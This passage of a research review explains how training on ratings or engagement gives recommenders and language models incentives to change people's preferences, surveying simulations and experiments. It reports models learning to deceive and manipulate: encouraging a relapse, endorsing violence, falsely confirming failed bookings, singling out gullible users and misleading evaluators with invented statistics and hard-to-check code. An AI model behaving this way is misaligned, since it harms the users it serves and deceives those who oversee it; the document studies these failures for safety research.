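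In the essay example with plain later replies, the changed writer gives 8 per session and the unchanged one 6, so the condition holds. If the assistant can flatter the unchanged writer in every session, both averages are 8 and the condition fails. The gap must be strict because, when the averages are equal, whether influence is optimal can depend on the horizon, however long it is. In a contrived case from the paper, influence earns 1 at every step, while leaving the person alone earns a tiny amount at first and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The long-run averages are equal, but influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one.

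The theorem does not specify how long a "sufficiently large" horizon is, and for a real person it could be longer than any horizon a developer would use. It also assumes that later rewards count in full. With discounting, the advantage after the change adds up to a finite amount, which may never make up for the reward lost in causing the change. The assumption that the person cannot change back is also strong, although Bob's case shows that influence can increase total reward without it if the system keeps renewing its effect.

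### When a longer horizon removes an incentive

The third effect of a longer horizon works in the opposite direction, since it can discourage influence that lowers the reward only later, as when a recommender loses users' trust through clickbait.

To put invented numbers on that example, suppose a trusting user gives a reward of 6 for ordinary news and 8 for clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the user gives only 2 for news and 3 for clickbait, and never regains trust. A recommender with a horizon of one picks clickbait every time. Over three recommendations it earns 8 + 3 + 3 = 14, whereas recommending news every time would have earned 18. A recommender that maximizes the sum of all three rewards would therefore not start with clickbait.

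The recommender still has a reason to finish with clickbait, because nothing after the third recommendation counts. Showing news twice and then clickbait earns 20. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the best policy with a fixed ending also shows news until the last step and then switches to clickbait. If the recommender instead looks a fixed number of steps ahead and plans again after each recommendation, it never reaches the last step of a plan, so it keeps showing news.

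The lost trust is bad for the recommender, so even at a horizon of one the recommender gains nothing by causing it. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless call this an incentive for influence. They use the term whenever every optimal policy changes how the person's cognitive state develops, compared with doing nothing. Their definition therefore includes side effects, which the definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes.

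A longer horizon helps with clickbait because disappointed users click less. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a stronger reaction, in which dissatisfied users may stop using the service, and finds that the content with the highest immediate reward is not necessarily the best for keeping them. But if users regret clickbait and keep clicking just as often, the harm won't show up in their clicks, however long the horizon.

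Users can also try to teach the system what they want, for example by not clicking on something tempting today. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyzes this as a game between a user and an algorithm that responds optimally. The user can steer the algorithm only if her planning horizon is longer than some threshold. Otherwise, the algorithm steers her towards its own objective. Giving users a way to signal dislike with a little effort, such as clicking a small button, makes steering easier, but some minimum horizon is still necessary.

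Another example from Carroll and colleagues combines all three effects of the horizon. Leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Trying to influence them earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from leaving the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Influence not yet possible | 1 |
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
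| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Changing a person's lasting preferences increases the system's total reward only at horizons from 6 to 15. At shorter horizons, the system either can't complete the change or can't regain the reward it gives up to make it. At longer horizons, rewards from the changed person decline so much that the system would do better without the change. A developer who tested this system only at horizons of 2 and 20 would find no incentive to change preferences at either.

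### Why researchers disagreed about myopia

Before this analysis, researchers had given conflicting advice about the horizon. Krueger and colleagues (2020) and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argued for keeping systems myopic to avoid incentives to influence people. Everitt and colleagues, and Farquhar and colleagues (2022), gave examples in which a system with a horizon of one still had such an incentive. In a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender, Chen suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence.

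These positions are compatible because they concern different cases. Myopia discourages influence that lowers reward now and raises it later, such as converting Bob when he scores each step beforehand. It doesn't discourage influence that raises the immediate score, such as converting Bob when he scores afterwards or flattering a writer who is about to rate the reply, and it makes clickbait worse.

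A system's horizon can also be unclear, since repeated retraining can lengthen the horizon of a nominally myopic system (see "How preferences change without planning for it"). Even a developer who knows the horizon may have no good one to choose. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons to reduce clickbait, but they warn that the same change could reward a recommender for building addictive habits. They present this as a hypothetical and say it is not yet known whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

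The essay assistant can run into the same difficulty. Suppose that writers who receive flattery later realize it was empty, and rate each later reply at 5 instead of 6. The flattering reply then earns 8, 13, 18 and 23 at horizons of one to four, and the plain reply earns 6, 12, 18 and 24. A developer who wants the plain reply to beat flattery would need a horizon of at least four, but at that horizon the preference-changing reply earns 29, more than either.

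## How preferences change without planning for it

With a horizon of one session, the preference-changing reply to the essay draft gets a 5, lower than both alternatives, so training gives the assistant no reason to produce it. The writer's taste can still change. A higher-rated reply may alter it as a side effect, or may earn its rating by persuading the writer of something they still believe long afterward. The developer may also be wrong about the horizon, because the way a company selects and retrains its systems can reward later ratings even when each training step counts only the next one.

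### Drift at a horizon of one

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated people who gradually get used to what a system gives them. In their model, a person's taste is a direction on a circle, and an item engages the person more the closer it lies to that direction. Users expect future feeds to look like the most common items in the current one, and they drift towards tastes that those feeds seem likely to satisfy. Users whose tastes lie in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them.

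All the users started with similar tastes. A myopic recommender learned to maximize engagement with the next choice, and a long-horizon recommender learned to maximize engagement over the long run. The long-horizon system moved users far from their starting tastes and gathered them in one region. The myopic system did the same to a lesser degree.

To measure the drift, the researchers scored each user's chosen items in three ways: by the user's tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had picked items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs. Its last two rows are for systems trained with a penalty on drift.

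| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the plain long-horizon system were the most engaged, but with items they would have rated slightly below zero under their original preferences. The gap between the first two columns is 7.57 for that system and 3.72 for the myopic one, so training with a horizon of one removed about half of the drift.

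The remaining half is a side effect. A myopic system shows what works best now, and users adapt to what they see. In this simulation, a recommendation changes the user's taste only after the user has chosen from it, so the change can't raise that recommendation's score, which is all a myopic system optimizes.

### Two meanings of "incentive"

Whether the myopic recommender has an incentive to change its users depends on the definition. It has no instrumental control incentive, because its reward doesn't depend on the users' later tastes. The broader definition in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which also counts side effects, can be written as a formula. If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, there is an incentive for influence when every optimal policy π* satisfies

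P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀).

Each side gives the probabilities of the paths the person's cognitive state could take. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that is rewarded only for acting unpredictably, so its best policy is to choose at random. Under the broad definition, this system has an incentive for influence if its random choices happen to change people, even though its reward doesn't depend on them. Most earlier work would call the change an accidental side effect.

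They chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are mild. Much of the earlier work tried to stop systems from gaining by changing people, and assumed that any remaining change would be fairly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) formalized that assumption as a condition called stability, which their own simulated recommender violates.

The broad definition doesn't cover every case that the narrow one does. Suppose a writer's trust in the assistant raises the ratings it receives, and the best policy is to give honest replies that leave this trust exactly where it would have been anyway. There is an incentive under the narrow definition because keeping the trust intact is a means to reward, but there is none under the broad definition because the writer ends up no different.

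The narrow definition is more useful for identifying what a developer could remove from the training signal. The broad one is more useful for predicting whether people will change, but it also covers an assistant that teaches a writer to cut repetition, and applying it requires a clear idea of what "doing nothing" would be.

### Penalizing the change itself

A side effect earns no reward that a developer could remove, but the developer can penalize the change in preferences instead. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues subtracted a penalty equal to the gap between how much a user enjoyed the chosen items and how much the user would have enjoyed them with "safe" preferences. They defined safe preferences in two ways, as the user's starting tastes and as the tastes the user would have under random recommendations. With the weights they chose, this amounts to training the system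 on the sum of the three scores in the table.

The penalized long-horizon system reaches a sum of 16.05, against 6.33 without the penalty. Some improvement was expected, since the penalized system was trained to maximize this sum. Its lead over the penalized myopic system, which reaches 12.90, is more informative because it shows that a longer horizon helps a system avoid drift once drift counts against the score. The penalty also reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%.

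Calculating the penalty for real users would require knowing how their tastes would have developed under a different recommender, which nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict this from records of what users saw and chose. They generated 10,000 records from the simulated users, used 7,500 for training, and assumed that the rule linking tastes to choices was known. They then trained recommenders using only the network's predictions and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalized system scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36, so the method still worked. The network ranked the two systems correctly but greatly overestimated the unpenalized system's score, predicting 7.17.

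The penalty also applies to good changes as well as bad ones. An essay assistant trained this way would lose points for convincing a writer that shorter is better. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. Measuring the penalty against how users would have changed under random recommendations allows some change, but still penalizes change caused by a good recommendation.

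### Persuasion that outlasts the rating

In the drift just described, the lasting change did not help earn the reward. But a change in a person can also earn a high rating and then persist. Suppose the assistant suggests opening the essay with a dramatic question and argues that all memorable essays start that way. The writer is convinced, prefers the new opening, and rates the reply highly. A month later, the writer still likes dramatic openings and uses one in a job application.

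As with Bob's conversion when he scores afterwards, myopic training rewards the change if it is present at the time of rating, regardless of how long it lasts. The training therefore has no tendency to favor arguments whose effects wear off.

If the developer collected ratings in a way that the argument couldn't sway, the assistant would have no reason to make the argument, and the lasting preference it produces wouldn't form. The same measure might do nothing to prevent a taste for praise that builds up as a side effect of replies that deserve their ratings.

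Some psychological experiments suggest how a brief exposure might have an effect that outlasts it. Krueger and colleagues cite work by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, who found that seeing a fake news story once makes people more likely to believe it, and that seeing it again adds to the effect. The effect did not occur for wildly implausible statements, such as that the world is a perfect cube, but a little plausibility was enough. Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to believe false trivia even when they could later identify it as wrong. These are changes in belief rather than in what people want, and the raters in the essay example would have heard an argument, not just a repeated claim. A later section covers how long such effects last.

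### How selection can add a horizon

A developer can set the horizon to one in the training code and still get a system that gives up reward now for reward later. Krueger and colleagues showed this with *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a system at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Developers use this method to find good training settings automatically, but it also adds a second layer of optimization that compares copies after their earlier actions have had time to take effect.

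*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* defines an incentive for a behavior as *present* if the behavior would improve performance, and as *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive were not there. Training with a horizon of one, where the learner optimizes only its immediate reward, is supposed to keep the incentive to influence the future hidden. The paper uses two very simple tests to check whether it does.

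One of them is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The reward at each step is as follows.

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next reward by a full point, so constant defection averages −0.5 and constant cooperation averages 0. A truly myopic learner should defect, so cooperation is the warning sign that the learner is accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later. The reply that changes the writer's preferences likewise accepts a lower rating now for higher ratings later.

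Learners trained in the ordinary way, with later rewards discounted to zero, almost always defected. With population-based training, they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each copy's learning rule still ignored later rewards. But a copy that tended to cooperate had usually cooperated on the previous move too, so its reward was higher when the method compared the copies and chose which to duplicate.

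The other test asks for predictions of two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training again settled on predicting zero, while population-based training with large populations often led to predictions that were less accurate now but made later ones more accurate.

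Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer method that adds up rewards over several steps. Cooperation appeared only when the sum covered more than one step, which fits the idea that cooperation arises because the outer method has a longer horizon. They also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer method. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, cooperation tended to coincide with a reward of 0 and defection with −0.5, so the learner credited cooperation with a reward that came from the previous move. The learner always defected without a specially chosen starting point, so this result shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

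### Shifting simulated readers

The same researchers then built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The system could therefore become more accurate by learning more about its users, making their interests easier to predict, or keeping the predictable users and losing the rest.

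The researchers trained 20 copies of the model in each of 20 trials, with and without population-based training. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. At the same level of accuracy, copies from population-based training had changed their users more than the other copies if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below.

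Some drift happened in every run because the researchers had built it into the users. The experiment shows only that the selection method can increase it. The results also depended on the audience starting out evenly mixed and on its makeup changing faster than individual interests did, and they did not hold when interests changed too quickly.

As a remedy, they proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner there, so it looks no better than its rivals when the method compares them. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior, cooperation, to nearly the level of ordinary training, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. In the Q-learning runs, context swapping entirely prevented cooperation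 from becoming the main behavior.

Swapping did not work for the news recommender. Under population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without that method it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the audiences' interests diverged, so a swapped recommender had to serve an audience it had not adapted to. In the simple tests, the task stayed the same wherever a learner was moved.

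A company could create the same selection pressure by hand. Suppose it runs several versions of an assistant for a month, each with its own group of users, and keeps the version with the highest ratings in the last week. Even if each version was trained myopically, one that taught its users to love easy praise in the first three weeks would have an advantage in the fourth. Moving users between versions during the trial, a form of context swapping, would weaken that advantage, but it would also give people an assistant that keeps changing.

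### Retraining on session length

A longer horizon can also enter through the number a system predicts. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video by its expected effect on watch time for the whole session. Such a system looks myopic, because it makes one choice at a time and simply picks the item with the highest prediction:

π(s) = the item a that maximizes Q̂(s, a).

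Here, s is the information the system has about the user, and Q̂ is the predicted total for the session if the system shows item a. That total also depends on what the system recommends afterwards, so when the company deploys the system, collects new data and retrains it, the predictions start to reflect the system's later recommendations.

In an invented example, a company shows users two videos per session. Users watch a documentary for 10 minutes. They watch their first quiz show for only 4 minutes, but it gives them a taste for the format, and they watch a second one for 20. The company starts with a system that nearly always shows documentaries and occasionally tries a quiz show at random.

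| Data collected from | Session total if a documentary comes first | Session total if a quiz show comes first | What the retrained system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original system | 10 + 10 = 20 | 4 + 10 = 14 | Starts with a documentary, but follows any quiz show with another |
| The retrained system | 10 + 10 = 20 | 4 + 20 = 24 | Starts with a quiz show |

After the first round, the system has learned only that people who have just seen a quiz show want another. This makes the first quiz show look better in the next round of data, and the system begins to create a taste for quiz shows without ever comparing plans. A system rewarded only for the minutes watched on the current video would have started with a documentary every time.

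Carroll and colleagues give a general argument for this. Fitting Q̂ to new data estimates how well the current policy does, and picking the item with the highest estimate improves on that policy. Alternating these two steps is a standard reinforcement learning method, which converges on the policy maximizing the long-term metric if the estimates are accurate enough. They conclude that such a system's effective horizon is best thought of as the longest horizon of any metric it optimizes. That could be an hour for session length, or months for subscriber retention.

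Real systems may fall well short of this. Long-term metrics are hard to predict accurately, and the users and available videos change between rounds. Recommenders also filter and reorder their choices to add variety. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one had yet studied how these factors affect a system's ability to influence people. The argument also depends on some variation in the data. If the original system in the example had never tried a quiz show, retraining could not have revealed the show's value.

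Retraining an assistant on ratings of single replies doesn't lengthen the horizon in this way, since each reply gets credit only for its own rating. But it can still entrench a change in preferences. If one version of the assistant has accustomed people to praise, the next version learns from those people's ratings. In discussing reward lock-in, Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that updating the reward model may not free someone from a state the system has kept them in, because the person may now ask to stay there.

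### Polarizing users for later clicks

These accidental routes differ from the case that first worried researchers, in which a system has a long horizon from the start and learns to use it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a small simulation of that case. A recommender shows one user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. It discounts later clicks by only 0.1% per step. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When left-wing users see a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing ones tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased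 polarization.

One study trained a Q-learning system on five types of simulated user. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their views. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern but showed left-wing articles first and right-wing articles afterward. The simulation did not allow centrists to be polarized, and the system mostly showed them centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

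This can increase total clicks. Showing a strong left user seven right-wing articles loses about 2 expected clicks, since each has a 10% chance of a click instead of 40%. If those articles push the user's left-wing preference to its limit, 15 left-wing articles shown afterwards get about 5 more clicks than they otherwise would.

However, a much cruder strategy did about as well. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had the most clicks per recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this concerning because training repeatedly settled on the polarizing policy even though a safer one earned similar rewards. But the random phase includes about three articles from the opposing side, so the crude strategy must have polarized its users somewhat too, and part of its reward may have come from that polarization even though it never learned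 to cause it.

With a horizon of one, a recommender that knew a user's politics would have had no reason to show opposing articles, and this polarization would largely have disappeared. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Krueger and colleagues, myopic systems changed their users anyway. The results differ because the researchers designed the users differently. In the political simulation, people rarely click the articles that change them, so showing those articles lowers the system's reward at first. In the other two, people grow to like what they are shown, so showing them what they already click on is enough to change their preferences.

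All three studies assumed these rules of preference change. Even the neural network that learned to predict users' tastes was trained on simulated people. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, which not every real setting would allow. The studies, published between 2020 and 2023, show that each mechanism can work, but the size of the simulated drift is weak evidence of how much real users' preferences change.

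## What language models trained on ratings have learned

Experiments have found that training language models on ratings produces replies that win more approval than they deserve, both from simulated users and from real evaluators. This is a narrower question than the one the recommender simulations tested. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that the same thing can happen in a widely used product. These are cases of rating shifts. Neither the experiments nor OpenAI's account measured whether a real person's preferences had changed.

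### Learning to flatter without planning to

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a hundred replies to the same request for comments on an essay will differ in tone, and a few will be gushing. Training, as OpenAI describes it for its own models, then makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If the gushing replies score well, some replies in the next round will be more gushing than any before, and training will reinforce those too if they score even better. Repeated rounds can therefore lead to more gushing replies without the model having to search for what scores well.

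Selection can also work fast. Suppose a model writes 160 replies, three of which gush, and the developer keeps the ten highest-rated replies as examples for it to imitate. If the gushing replies get the three highest ratings, they make up about 2% of what the model wrote but 30% of what it learns to imitate.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran a loop of this kind on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, because companies usually get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply rather than a choice between two replies to the same prompt. In each round, the current model held 160 new conversations per environment, and users rated them. The ten highest-rated conversations in each environment became good examples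 and the ten lowest-rated became bad ones. The updated model then started the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The users were language models too. In most environments, another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each reply from the user's point of view, on a scale of 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none repeated during training.

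| Environment | Turns | What raises the simulated ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful habit that tempts the user | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Not hearing that the booking failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
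| Action advice | 2 | Having tried something risky and enjoyed it | To play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some cases involving action advice, and it tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The speed surprised the researchers, because the best-rated replies often directly contradicted the model's safety training and could be discovered only through random variation.

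### When the conversation ends after one reply

The therapy and political conversations each had one reply and one rating, so nothing the model wrote could improve a later rating. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had promised his wife to stay off heroin asked whether to take a little before a food critic's visit. The trained model called it a great idea. In a political conversation, a user hinted that force is sometimes necessary, and the model defended violence, using Stalin as a positive example.

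These simulated users already wanted approval when the conversation began, and the model learned to give it. This is feedback gaming. It could hardly be a change in lasting preferences, because each simulated user exists for one rating and follows fixed instructions on how to give it. Calling the result a rating shift also assumes that a real person in the chef's position would later think less of the reply. That is plausible for someone who has just described a promise to stay clean, but the simulation can't confirm it because it ends after the rating.

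The researchers also gave a model trained on therapy talk a private scratchpad and very forcefully told it to look for the root of its motives before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that it had to validate a man's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Every training conversation had ended after one reply, so training could never have rewarded the man's return, even though the passage reads like a long-term plan. The model had also not used a scratchpad during training. Williams and colleagues describe such passages as motivated reasoning and warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

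### When an early reply can affect a later rating

In booking assistance and action advice, the model could reply a second time. Training scored each conversation by its average rating and used every reply in a successful conversation as an example to imitate. The first reply therefore got credit for the second rating, giving training a horizon of two replies. Training could then favor a first reply that earned a lower rating itself if it led to a higher second rating.

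In booking assistance, the model tries to reserve a table or a flight through a software tool, and the tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong. In one example, the error message included an instruction not to provide false information, and the model confirmed a table for two anyway.

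The lie can raise the next rating, so its benefit doesn't depend on the second turn. It misinforms the user, like the false claim to have checked every quotation in the essay. The couple would discover the truth at the restaurant, after the last rating that counts. A horizon long enough to include that evening could remove the advantage of lying, much as a longer horizon discourages clickbait.

Action advice, in which the user is unsure whether to do something risky, makes more use of the second turn. A separate model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the reply, and the simulation then decides at random, with a probability based on that estimate. Users who go ahead have a good time at first, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. In one case, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The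 trained model suggested taking a little break. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderfully free, and the model congratulated them.

Here a first reply can raise a later rating by changing what the person does and how they feel, which is the closest these experiments come to rewarding a change that carries over. But only one decision and a good mood carry over, and only within the same conversation. The researchers also wrote the link between risky actions and better ratings into the simulation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The results also don't show how much the second rating contributed to the nudging, since reassuring advice may have raised the first rating too.

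Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute these results to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long horizons improve. They may be right, but these experiments provide no example of a language model learning to gradually change a person's preferences, such as by teaching a writer to love easy praise.

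### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Most people who ask a therapy chatbot for help with an addiction would presumably not reward it for encouraging a relapse. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy talk experiment with a mixed population. Some users were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval with harmful replies, and the rest rated sound advice higher. Each conversation opened with notes, presented as the chatbot's memory, that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

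Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In one of the researchers' examples, a restaurant owner called Mateo had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes about him described him as open to feedback about his anger, the model praised his honesty and asked what lay behind the stress. When they said he believed the chatbot was infallible, it told him to yell more often and with more passion. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings, because most users would have rated the bad advice poorly, while gameable users rated it more highly than good advice.

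Notes that call a user gullible may make it obvious whom to mislead, so Williams and colleagues removed that clue in follow-up tests where half of the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the model learned to mislead the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to mislead the gullible users, possibly because the word "gullible" prompts a safety-trained model to be careful.

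The model had more trouble telling gameable users from others when there were no notes and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. It had trouble after one message but did better with two turns, because the user's answer to its first reply gave it more information. In another version, the opening messages were identical, and the model often misidentified the type of user. In these two hardest settings, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. An early exchange can therefore help a model raise later ratings just by revealing what kind of person is rating. Half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so the results don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from such subtle clues.

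### Tests that missed the problem

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some environments. In booking assistance, though, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

Standard tests also measured the damage poorly. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user offers an opinion. The other measures how much its comments on a poem, argument or proof change when the user says they like or dislike it. Lower scores are better.

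| Model | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. The model trained with safety examples scored better than the original on all three tests, although it still encouraged harmful habits in therapy conversations. Quiz questions and poems contain few of the cues that triggered the behavior, so a developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training to find it.

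### How much simulated users can prove

One possible objection is that training produced bad replies because the researchers told simulated users to reward them. Williams and colleagues answer that they set out to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does. For that purpose, the simulated users don't have to be typical. If even a small minority of real users rate as the simulation assumes, the 2% result suggests that training can produce a model that finds and exploits them.

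They also give reasons to expect such a minority. People like replies that support their own views, often rate a reply before any harm becomes visible, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Running the experiment on real people would have meant repeatedly releasing a model that was learning to encourage drug use.

This is a good answer to the objection that the result is an artifact, particularly as the same behavior emerged in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. It is less persuasive about how easily the behavior would arise in a real product. The simulated users scored every reply and followed consistent rules, and the researchers trained only on the extremes. Real users rate few replies, and the same person may rate similar replies differently on different days, so a real minority would produce a weaker training signal. Estimating how much weaker requires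 data from real users.

### Real evaluators and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge the output of models before and after RLHF, on tasks where the right answer was known. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them self-described teachers, writers, editors or students. Each could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments, and none knew which version of the model had produced the output.

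Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model with RLHF. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between the students' own judgments.

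After training, evaluators approved of more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

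In the first row, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't be explained by a change in which questions the model failed.

Evaluators in the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF version (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the result. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people. The researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

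After RLHF, wrong answers were harder to catch with a quick check. The reading model had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and they relied on selective quotations or convincing invented statistics. Programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people look for first. In one example, the RLHF version's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

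The model was trained against an automatic reward and had no contact with the evaluators, but it learned to exploit weaknesses that the reward and the evaluators shared. Wen and colleagues also tried a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

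The arguments gave the evaluators false beliefs about which answers were right. There is little reason to think the arguments also changed what the evaluators wanted, because their pay depended on finding the right answer. Each evaluator saw a question only once, so the study can't show whether the false beliefs lasted beyond the session. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not vary the evaluators' skill. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, though people who supply public ratings often spend less than three minutes on them.

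### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Besides the user ratings, the update's changes included work on memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but by OpenAI's account, together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

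It is not entirely clear what was new about the thumbs data. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, describes such feedback as part of how it teaches its models in general, so the change may have been to use it as a separate reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI also saw cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the therapy simulation, the model had used notes about users to identify which ones to mislead.

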